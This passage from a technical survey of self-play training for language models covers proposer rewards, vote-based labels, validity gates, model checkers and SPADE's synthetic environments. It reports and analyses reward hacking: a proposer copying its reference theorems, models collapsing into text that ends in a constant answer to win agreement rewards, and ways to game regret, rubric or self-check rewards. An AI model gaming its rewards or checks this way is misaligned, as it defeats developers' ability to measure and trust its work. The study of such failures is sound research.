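A model with 7 billion parameters reportedly solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion, but it had far more attempts. The small model passed the large one's score after roughly 200 rounds and about 6.3 million generations. It tried every theorem eight times per round, or about 1,600 times in total. Those attempts account for some 5.3 million of the generations, and most of the rest were for the proposer's problems. The large model had four attempts at each theorem, or 13,292 in all.

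The small model's total is also cumulative. A theorem counts as solved if any version of the model proved it once, even if the final version cannot prove it. The large model's score is its pass@4, the share of theorems it proves at least once in four attempts. Bailey and colleagues call this a "yardstick". The result shows that long training can find proofs that a much larger model misses in four attempts, but not that the small model became the better prover. A fairer test would give both finished models the same number of attempts at theorems that neither had trained on.

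Some evidence suggests that the small model itself improved. The share of target theorems it solved within a single round of eight attempts rose steadily during training, so the cumulative total of solved theorems did not come only from repeated guessing.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

Difficulty and clarity are indirect signs that a problem is useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to estimate usefulness more directly, from how training on a problem would change the solver's weights. A gradient measures how the error on a solution responds to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. If the gradients for a new problem and a set of reference problems point the same way, training on the new problem should also lower the error on the reference problems.

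Let g be the gradient for a verified solution to the new problem, and r the gradient for the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference error by about η(g · r). This product also grows when g is simply longer, so the reward uses only the angle between the two gradients:

reward = cos(g, r) = (g · r) ÷ (|g| × |r|)

For example, suppose a solver has only two weights and the reference gradient is (4, 3). If a problem's gradient is also (4, 3), its dot product with the reference is 25 and its cosine is 1. A problem with the gradient (20, 0) has a cosine of only 0.8, but its dot product is 80 because its gradient is longer. The second problem therefore scores higher by dot product but lower by cosine. Only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts earn this reward.

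In a test on Absolute Zero's Python puzzles, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Training started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gave these average scores:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver role trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

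The last two rows average three runs each. CompassPlay's lead in coding is fairly convincing, but its 2.7-point lead in mathematics is smaller than the standard deviation of its runs, which was 2.9 points. The paper describes mathematics as out of domain because the solver trained only on code, but the reference problems aimed the reward at mathematics. Computing the gradients also takes time, so CompassPlay averaged 95 GPU-hours per run, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At 69 GPU-hours per run, its leads shrink to 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

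### A proposer that copied its reference

CompassPlay's second test used the 3,323 theorems from SGS, but the proposer started from theorems that the solver had already proved. The proof of each starting theorem supplied the reference gradient. The proposer could easily earn reward by copying the starting theorem, since a copy has nearly the same gradient as the original. By round 75, 96 per cent of the problems eligible for reward were close copies of their starting theorems. In a check at round 39, 77.5 per cent were the same theorem with only the names changed.

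The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 scores 0.095, while a new problem with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.3 scores 0.28. With this factor, the share of close copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from round 60 onwards.

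After 150 rounds, CompassPlay with the novelty factor had solved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. However, each method had only one run, and the final difference is 21 theorems, or 0.6 per cent of the total. When both curves are nearly flat, a small difference in theorems solved can produce a large difference in the time taken to reach the same count.

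Other comparisons are uncertain too, because each reward was tested in only one run. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the run using the cosine reward without the novelty factor solved 3.1 more theorems than the run using the difficulty reward, although most of its problems were copies. Either the copies did little harm, or differences of a few theorems are noise. The run with the novelty factor added solved 13.6 more theorems than the difficulty-reward run, and the run rewarding novelty alone solved 7.9 fewer.

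The CompassPlay paper also tests SGS's guide reward in this setup, but it shows the result only as a curve and gives no total. The claimed saving is relative to the difficulty reward. Beating the guide reward here would not show that CompassPlay beats SGS, because SGS starts from unsolved theorems and most of its advantage comes from that choice.

### Problems that differ only in wording

CompassPlay's novelty factor compares tokens, so a proposer could satisfy it by rewording the same mathematics. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in R-Zero, which groups the questions in each batch by shared phrases and lowers the reward more for questions in larger groups. Suppose one question asks how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and another asks how many motorcycles and cars make up 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. They share few phrases,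 so the penalty could miss that both reduce to x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28.

R-Zero's proposer appeared to repeat earlier questions more often as training went on, even though its penalty for repetition fell. The penalty covered only the current batch, so it didn't catch questions repeated from earlier rounds. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, it classified 71 per cent as repeats at first and 84 per cent later.

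Li and colleagues' method, R-Diverse, uses another model to turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, replacing names such as "chickens" with plain variables. R-Diverse then compares the programs and penalises a question that is too similar to any earlier one, or to the earlier questions as a whole. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it does not forget them. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

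| Model | Before training | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Diverse, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

R-Zero and R-Diverse give similar results after three rounds. By round five, the 4B model has lost almost all its gains under R-Zero but has continued to improve under R-Diverse. Both methods treat the solver's most common answer as correct, so errors in those answers cannot by themselves explain the difference. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds lowered the 4B model's final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing problems by their wording instead of by programs lowered it by 2.1.

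R-Diverse reduced repetition, but 53 per cent of its later questions were still repeats, according to GPT-4o. Li and colleagues note that their measure needs questions that a program can solve, so it may not carry over to subjects that are hard to formalise.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) explain why a growing number of solved problems can hide a lack of variety. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if any solver would find them about equally hard. In their model, a proposer that moves at random along these links can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially if every group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it. If each round added 10 per cent, 100 theorems would become more than 11,000 after 50 rounds, but these could all be longer and longer sums.

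Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the solver can prove. A solver that can prove six theorems close together in the network has fewer nearby theorems to try next than one whose six are spread across it. They suggest a proposer that favours problems that share few nearby theorems.

### Whether the guide can be gamed

The copying in CompassPlay shows that a proposer can game a gradient measure. SGS is less vulnerable to copying because its targets are unsolved theorems. All eight attempts to prove a copy will usually fail, so the proposer gets no reward for it.

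The guide's rubric also means that the proposer can earn as much from hard, irrelevant problems as from useful ones. A statement unrelated to the target gets 1 for relevance, but if it is simple and has no redundant assumptions, its total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 out of 8. With a pass rate of 1/8, it earns 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. A lemma that would directly help with the target can score 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and with a pass rate of 1/2 it also earns 3.5.

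Bailey and colleagues report no such drift, and the guide's average score stayed high throughout training. But the score would also stay high if the proposer had learned to write problems that the guide overrates. Independent ratings of problems sampled from each stage of training would help show whether this happened.

They also examined the last 300 theorems that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving a theorem, more of the problems written for that theorem became suitable for training. We would expect this whether or not the problems helped, because a solver that is improving at a topic will start to solve both the theorem and the easier related problems.

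A more direct test is to train a copy of the solver on a group of problems and measure whether it improves. A method called SOAR uses that improvement as the proposer's reward, but this takes a lot of compute. CompassPlay's own version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, more than CompassPlay needed for 200. Its coding score fell from 46.6 to 42.2, though this was one run that departed from the original method in several ways.

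Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest theorems, because the problems that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to rate problems more highly if the solver proved their targets soon afterwards. But such a guide would also learn to give high ratings to problems that did not help, when the solver was about to prove the target anyway.

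## Filtering tasks and grading without an answer key

A clear and relevant problem can still mislead the solver if its answer key is wrong. Absolute Zero avoids this by running the code, and SGS by checking each proof with the Lean compiler. Many subjects have no program that can check answers, so R-Zero and similar systems treat the solver's most common answer as correct, which works only while that answer is usually right. A validity gate can remove questions that have no definite answer, but it cannot correct a wrong answer.

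### When most attempts share an error

Suppose a solver makes 16 attempts at a problem. Twelve make the same mistake and four are right. One kind of agreement reward pays each attempt the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so a wrong attempt earns 12/16 = 0.75 and a right one earns 4/16 = 0.25. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean, which is 0.625:

| Answer | Attempts | Agreement reward | Advantage | Advantage with a correct answer key |
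|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Right | 4 | 0.25 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The update is the exact reverse of the one a correct answer key would produce. A simple vote, which assigns a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to any other, gives the same advantages here. Training makes the mistake more common, and once all 16 attempts make it, every advantage is zero and the checker's verdicts can no longer correct it.

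Rewarding agreement works better when wrong answers differ from one another. If the 12 wrong attempts gave 12 different answers, each would earn 1/16, or about 0.06, while each of the four right attempts would still earn 0.25. The method therefore depends on the model's mistakes being less alike than its correct answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse how quickly a vote strengthens the leading answer. If training continued until it had fully optimised one round's reward, the odds of that answer would change as follows:

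new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round. With β = 1, the wrong answer's odds would rise from 3:1 to about 8:1 and then 22:1, so its share would go from 75 to 89 to 96 per cent. Real updates make only part of this change each time. The analysis assumes that the leading answer never changes and that every update makes it more common. Under those assumptions, the model ends up giving only the answer it gave most often at the start, whether or not that answer is right.

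### Early gains and later collapse

Despite this risk, training on votes can work well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems without using the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. At its peak, the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on was roughly double its starting accuracy. With two of the training sets, this peak matched the peak from training with correct answers.

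Results were worse on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training with correct answers achieved, and then fell sharply. At the same time, the vote reward jumped and the model's behaviour suddenly diverged from the original. Its responses became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because voting doesn't involve checking the answer against the question.

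*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two science questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly after 846 training steps. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All of its attempts at each question agreed, so both answers earned full reward. The model could still do the calculations, but after training it ignored the results when giving its final answers.

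He and colleagues tested how general this pattern is, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with a vote and four rewards based on the model's confidence. He and colleagues found that all five eventually failed, but in different ways:

- Voting and a measure called self-certainty, which rewards a strong preference for particular next tokens, declined most slowly.
- A reward for the total probability of a response made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability.
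- Two rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

Changing the training settings mostly affected when the collapse happened. Even with the most stable combination, it happened after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Training collapsed within 600 steps when it used 512 or more problems, but not when it used 32 or 128. The results for 32, 128 and 512 held across three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing how it answers others. Votes are therefore more suitable for adapting a model to a small test set than for long training.

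The model can improve even when the votes are wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the voted answers were correct, yet scores on two competition benchmarks had risen. The model may have learned to finish its answers in the required form, or to favour the answers it already preferred on other problems, where many of those answers were right.

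An experiment on single problems supports the second explanation. He et al. used a confidence reward to train a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. However, training directly on those two had also corrected them, so they were easy cases.

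A rise in test scores is poor evidence that a model's own labels are accurate. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works. The paper lists other possible sources of gains, including rewards unrelated to correctness and test problems the model had already seen.

The time to collapse also varies between models. With rewards from votes on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, whereas a Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable. He et al. propose using this time to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Among the seven models they tested, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of rewards match the true ones, so measuring it requires an answer key, although they say the method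 doesn't need one.

### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

These experiments used human-written problems. In R-Zero, the proposer writes the questions and makes them harder as the solver improves, which can make the vote less reliable. The solver answers each of 8,000 candidate questions ten times. Training keeps a question only if three to seven of its answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the label.

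Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these labels by comparing them with GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The labels matched 79 per cent of the time in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. GPT-4o can also be wrong, especially on harder questions, so some of the decline may come from its mistakes.

Accuracy was lower in a separate check with Gemini. The check covered four rounds and compared R-Zero's two models with a version that uses one model for both roles. The mathematics score before training was 42.6.

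| Round | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With two models, the score peaked in the third round, when more than half of the labels were wrong. But most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. With one shared set of weights, the labels were less accurate and the score declined earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote.

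Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of collapse, because models of different sizes began to get worse at different levels of label accuracy. The 0.6B model peaked after one round, when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 48.8 per cent. They suspect that a loss of variety also played a part, which fits R-Diverse's finding that R-Zero's proposer increasingly repeats earlier questions.

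R-Zero's own design causes part of the problem. Its proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree, and the filter keeps only questions near that level. The solver's vote is less reliable on these questions than on ones where nine of ten answers agree. Absolute Zero does not face this conflict, because the interpreter's answer is equally reliable on easy and hard puzzles. Widening R-Zero's filter might not help, though, since removing it lowered the 4B model's average from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

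Other systems show the same decline. *AERO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five rounds on increasingly difficult questions, and by the last round only 35 per cent of the labels chosen by vote were correct. The paper's alternative, independent counterfactual correction, produced more accurate labels throughout, but its accuracy also fell as the questions became harder.

Label accuracy does not always fall. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that it rose over three rounds of training on an existing collection of unlabelled problems, even as the method selected harder ones. As the solver improves on such a collection, its votes can become more accurate. A proposer that keeps looking for questions that are hard for the solver can cancel out this benefit.

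Asking the same question in different words can make voting more robust. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across the original question and a rephrased version. On the MATH dataset, its voting accuracy stayed stable for three Qwen models, while that of ordinary voting fell sharply. Rephrasing should expose mistakes caused by particular wording, but not a model that answers 0 to everything, because its answers to both versions would match.

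### What a validity gate changes

In the experiments above, the reward came from the model's own answers. *Survive or Collapse* tests whether the choice of tasks matters more than the source of the reward. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base both to write short Python programs and to predict what they print. A filter, called the gate, admitted a program to training only if it ran without an error and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any program in a readable format could enter.

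The solver was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other attempts, 16 in all. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which was calculated using either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives the accuracy for seven combinations.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Control language |
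|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Interpreter | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every run with the gate improved, while every run without it fell below 1 per cent. With the gate on, replacing the interpreter's answers with agreement lowered results by only 4 points. The models showed the same split when tested on predicting a program's input and on writing code.

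Without the gate, the solvers trained on agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their agreement reward was close to 1 while their true accuracy was close to 0. Giving the solver correct answers did not help on Python either. The paper attributes this to programs with more than one possible output, such as one that prints a set of words, whose order can change between runs. A solver can then predict a valid output and still receive no reward.

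This explanation seems incomplete. An uninformative reward would probably leave accuracy near its starting value of 14 per cent, not push it almost to zero. The proposer's reward may have contributed. Under the paper's definition, the proposer earns the full reward of 1 for a program whose output the solver never predicts correctly, whereas it would earn nothing under Absolute Zero's rule. Without a gate, the proposer could therefore increase its reward by writing unpredictable programs. The experiments varied the source of the answers used to compute the rewards but did not test a different difficulty reward, so they do not show that every reward would fail without a gate.

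### A language with no ambiguous answers

The control language was designed to separate the effects of ambiguous programs from those of agreement. It has 15 operations on whole numbers and two variables, x and y. For example, ADD(MUL(x, 2), y) gives 7 when x is 3 and y is 1. A valid expression always gives the same whole number for the same input. The gate checks each expression on 25 pairs of values for x and y, and rejects expressions such as DIV(x, y), which fails when y is zero.

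Agreement without the gate caused a collapse here too, from 53 per cent to 38 and 18 per cent, so ambiguous Python output cannot be the only cause. Solvers that received the interpreter's answers did not collapse, which supports the paper's claim that ambiguity was what harmed them on Python.

The gains in this language are much less certain than the losses. Each test used 150 expressions, so the standard error of a score near 53 per cent is about 4 points. The runs with the gate finished 7 to 10 points above the starting score, and one run without it finished 5 points above.

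The paper also reports a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". On Python, with no gate and an agreement reward for the solver, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's answers. The paper suggests that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The evidence is a comparison of two runs that ended at almost the same accuracy. In the control language, the run with the interpreter-based proposer finished at 38 per cent, compared with 18 for the other run, so better information for the proposer was not harmful in every respect.

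### How strict the gate has to be

The paper then let some faulty programs through. The leak rate is the chance that the gate admits a program that fails its check, not the share of faulty programs in the training data. For instance, if half the proposals fail, a leak rate of 40 per cent makes about 29 per cent of admitted programs faulty (0.2 out of 0.7). The solver's reward came from agreement in all these runs.

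With a 5 per cent leak, Python accuracy barely changed, going from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent, but the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Python accuracy was still 65.1 per cent at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but dropped to 0.4 per cent at a leak rate of 40 per cent.

This collapse did not show in the average score across several kinds of test. At the 40 per cent leak rate, the average was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on. With a strict gate, the average was 61.9 per cent. A team that tracked only the average, with no strict run for comparison, could miss the failure.

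Self-play may be more sensitive to a faulty filter than training on fixed tasks. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that training with a noisy checker makes a model worse only when the checker does worse than chance. A filter that admits all valid programs and 40 per cent of faulty ones is still much better than chance. But *Survive or Collapse* argues that in self-play, faulty tasks also change what the proposer writes next, so the errors build up.

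The paper tested whether a leak does less harm later in training by using a strict gate for 150 steps and then introducing a 5 per cent leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent with the strict gate. Yet a 5 per cent leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point. The later leak may do more harm, but a difference this large also suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

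The claim that a strict gate ensures stability has similar limits. The problems in DAPO are competition problems with known answers, yet training on votes collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments. The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* used one model and lasted no more than 700 steps, so longer runs might also have collapsed.

The gate also relies on a check outside the model. It runs each program, and the same run produces the correct output with almost no extra computation. A developer who can build this gate therefore has little reason to use agreement rewards for the same task. Agreement would be more useful in history or biology, but nobody has an equally reliable test there of whether a question has a single answer.

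### When few proposals are usable

Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving. When the gate was strict and the solver received the interpreter's answers, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored tasks, until it levelled off at step 440. Late in a run with a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of new proposals entered the training pool.

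Relaxing the gate did not help. The share of usable proposals stayed about the same up to a leak rate of 20 per cent, and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. The main obstacle was the difficulty requirement, because the proposer could no longer write enough programs at the right level for the solver. *Survive or Collapse* suggests adding outside tasks occasionally or planning task difficulty differently.

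A validity gate rejects invalid tasks but not pointless ones. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every check, as would one with 50 lines of irrelevant arithmetic. The proposer's reward, or a guide like the one in SGS, has to discourage such tasks.

### Training a model to check answers

When no program can check an answer, the model can sometimes check it instead. This is most promising when checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 25 from 3, 4 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 7 + 4 = 25 is easy.

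He and colleagues trained models on 4,000 of these puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions. The models solved more puzzles than models trained with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the solver exploited errors in the checking, but their accuracy later recovered and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just above 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on the model's ability to follow the checker's instructions.

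*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write, answer and grade questions about long documents. As questioner, the model writes a question and a reference answer from some of the documents. As responder, it answers the question. As verifier, it judges eight times whether the two answers mean the same thing, and the majority decides the verdict. The verifier can accept "1.5 million" when the reference says "1,500,000", which a simple text comparison would reject.

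The verifier is also rewarded for agreement, earning 1 for each judgement that matches the majority. A verifier that accepted everything would therefore earn full reward. As a safeguard, the verifier trains on cases where its majority verdict matches that of a simple rule, which accepts any response containing the reference answer. If the verifier accepts an answer that the rule rejects, this filter can keep the mistake out of its training.

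The responder's reward is less protected against false acceptances. The responder earns 1 if either the rule or the verifier accepts its answer. This credits correct answers with unusual wording, but it also rewards a wrong answer if either check accepts it by mistake. A response that listed many possible answers could satisfy the rule even if the responder could not identify the correct one.

SPELL's results suggest that its checker was accurate enough to be useful. SPELL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across six benchmarks from 26.7 to 40.6, close to the 40.8 reached by training on a fixed set of questions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. For the much stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, SPELL added 2.0 points and the fixed set added nothing. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to SPELL's questions, which get harder as the model improves.

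### Checks that can tell right from wrong

A checker can also write out how an answer should be tested. In *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one model writes both solutions to science questions and a set of checks, such as whether the units match or whether working backwards gives the original values. A separate, fixed model applies every check to every solution. The method aims to avoid checks that are trivial, too lenient or all alike, because these would produce agreement without separating good solutions from bad ones.

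The first stage uses correct answers for between 1 and 10 per cent of the questions. A check that passes every right solution earns the share of wrong solutions it rejects. A check that rejects any right solution gets the same share as a penalty. Suppose there are three right solutions and five wrong ones:

| What the check does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes all 3 right solutions and rejects 4 wrong ones | +0.8 |
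| Accepts everything | 0 |
| Rejects everything | −1 |
| Rejects 1 right solution and 4 wrong ones | −0.8 |

This removes the benefit of accepting everything. However, a check that rejects a correct solution and accepts all the wrong ones also gets 0, when it should get a penalty.

The second stage has no answer key. A solution counts as right if it passes more than a set share of the checks, for example 80 per cent. To discourage trivial checks, Sci-CoE converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then rewards checks that are close to the group's average, assuming they are less likely to be off topic, and adds a separate reward for variety. If most checks share a mistake, however, the average will share it too, and agreement among checks can then mislead the model just as agreement among answers can.

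Checkers that give a score instead of a yes or no can give every solution a middling score. Suppose a checker can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, both are equally likely, and its penalty is the square of the difference between its score and the truth, which is 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 gives an average penalty of 0.5. The checker does best by scoring every solution 0.5, but the solver then gets the same reward for each attempt and learns nothing. Rewarding the checker only when its score is within, say, 0.2 of the truth would remove the advantage of scoring 0.5.

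Another risk is that a model trained with one reward for both solving and checking can make its own checking easier. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right solution and 1 for a correct verdict. If it solves 30 per cent of problems and judges 60 per cent of its solutions correctly, it averages 0.9 points per problem. It would earn 1 point every time by leaving each answer blank and marking it wrong. A developer could prevent this by rewarding verdicts only on problems where at least one attempt was right.

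The Critic-Discernment Game trains the solver to judge criticism. After the solver answers a problem, it faces a critic that may be trying to help or mislead it. The solver should correct a wrong answer after useful criticism and keep a right one after misleading criticism. Rewarding the solver for this still requires knowing which answers are right.

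## Synthetic environments for agents that act

Apart from the games, most tasks so far have ended in a single answer, such as a number, a proof or a predicted output. An agent that repairs software or manages orders takes many steps, and each step can change what it can do next. To train such an agent, a proposer has to supply a small working environment along with the task.

### What an environment contains

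A synthetic environment needs five parts. The table shows them for a file-handling task based on an example in SPADE's instructions to its proposer.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A folder called "document" holds three text files |
| Actions | List a folder, change folder, create a folder, move a file |
| Transition rules | Moving a file takes it out of one folder and puts it in another. If the target folder doesn't exist, the result is an error message |
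| Goal | Create a folder called "temp" and move report.txt into it |
| Checker | Looks for report.txt in "temp" |

A language model can write all five parts as one Python program. SPADE uses a standard layout in which a `reset` function sets up the starting state and a `step` function takes an action and returns the new situation and any reward. GameSmith's models wrote only part of each game and left the rest to fixed code, whereas SPADE's proposer also writes the checker.

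This freedom creates more ways for a task to fail. SPADE's instructions describe faulty success conditions as the biggest source of broken environments, and give examples:

- The checker requires at least 5 monitors in stock, but the shop starts with 8, so the agent can skip the step.
- The agent has to book a visit "next week", but the checker accepts only dates from 22 January, which nothing in the environment reveals.
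- The checker looks for the word "laptop" in a list of order records, where a plain word can never match, so the task has no end.

All three programs would run without an error.

### How SPADE writes and tests its environments

In SPADE, Liu and colleagues train one model as both proposer and solver, which they call the Environment Designer and the Reasoning Agent. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The proposer receives a random document from a collection of 15,000, along with some earlier environments that were useful for training. It writes a new environment.
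2. A program loads the environment, resets it and tries a few actions. If it crashes, the proposer tries again, up to five times.
3. The model reads the environment's code and writes a hint of a few sentences, which must not give the exact answer.
4. The solver plays the environment 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
5. The solver practises on the same set of environments for four training steps, or eight in tool use. A new set then replaces them.

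For reasoning, the proposer writes games in batches of 24 that cover three skills, including logical deduction and spatial reasoning. For tool use, it writes simulated tools, a database for them to change, and three to five instructions that arrive one at a time. The solver earns a reward only if it completes every instruction.

The check on games shows that a program runs, but not that anyone can win. Tool-use environments must pass two more checks. A program evaluates each success condition on the starting state to catch conditions that crash, and a language model looks for steps that are impossible or already complete at the start.

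### Rewarding the difference a hint makes

SPADE's proposer reward is based on regret, which it estimates from the solver's scores:

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

If the solver has mastered an environment, the hint adds nothing and regret is about zero. Regret is also zero if the environment is impossible, since the solver fails either way. Regret is high when the solver fails alone but succeeds with the hint. In one training environment, the hint raised the average score from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65.

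A proposer could exploit this measure by hiding a secret code and revealing most of it in the hint. Regret would be high, but the solver would learn nothing useful. Regret makes up only 40 per cent of the reward. The other 60 per cent depends on the solver's win rate without the hint. This part is highest when the win rate is between 40 and 60 per cent, and falls to zero at 15 and 85 per cent.

This combination can still reward games of chance. A game decided by a coin toss would earn 0.6 out of 1 for its win rate, even with a useless hint, while an environment that the solver never wins alone but always wins with the hint would earn only 0.4. Regret is also noisy. If a game has only wins and losses and the true win rate is one half, the difference in win rate between two sets of 16 plays has a standard error of 0.18. SPADE divides regret by 0.15 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance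 alone can produce a large part of the regret reward.

For the two smaller models, measured regret was negative for long periods, and the hints sometimes misled the solver. Both models still improved, so their gains probably did not depend on an accurate regret signal. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, training can settle only where hints no longer help anywhere. The proof assumes that every hint raises the solver to its best achievable score, but misleading hints do not.

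### Gains in reasoning and tool use

The table gives average scores on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks. One comparison used a fixed set of environments that the same model had written before training. The other used RLVE, which has 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty.

| Model | Before training | Fixed set by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
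| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Four of the eight benchmarks consist of generated puzzles, which resemble the training games more closely than the other four do. The 30B model gained an average of 13.2 points on the puzzles and 2.9 on the rest, which cover competition mathematics, science and coding. So about four fifths of the overall gain came from the puzzle benchmarks. In competition mathematics, RLVE did better than SPADE on the two smaller models.

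SPADE's lead over RLVE grew from less than 2 points on the smaller models to 5.3 on the largest, partly because RLVE lowered the 30B model's scores in mathematics, science and coding. RLVE had raised both smaller models' scores in those subjects.

In tool use, SPADE improved every model on all three benchmarks. The 30B model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, 5.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench. The gains were larger on tests that were more similar to the training environments. Liu and colleagues had designed the proposer's instructions for this type of task, although the proposer never saw the benchmark questions.

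The SPADE paper also compares SPADE with other systems that generate tool environments, using scores from those systems' own papers. These scores come from different starting models and test set-ups. SPADE's 30B model has the highest listed scores on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent, but it scored 52.6 on τ²-bench, compared with 61.8 for the same-sized AgentScaler. At 8B, SPADE does not lead on any of the three benchmarks.

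### Which parts of SPADE matter

Liu and colleagues changed parts of the method in turn, using the 30B model and the same eight benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| No proposer training and no memory of earlier environments | 40.5 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
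| Different proposer reward | 55.9 |
| Full method | 58.3 |

Each version was scored at the point in training where it did best on these same benchmarks, so all the scores may be slightly too high. The versions without memory or documents peaked after about 111 steps and then got worse, while the full method stayed strong until late in the run.

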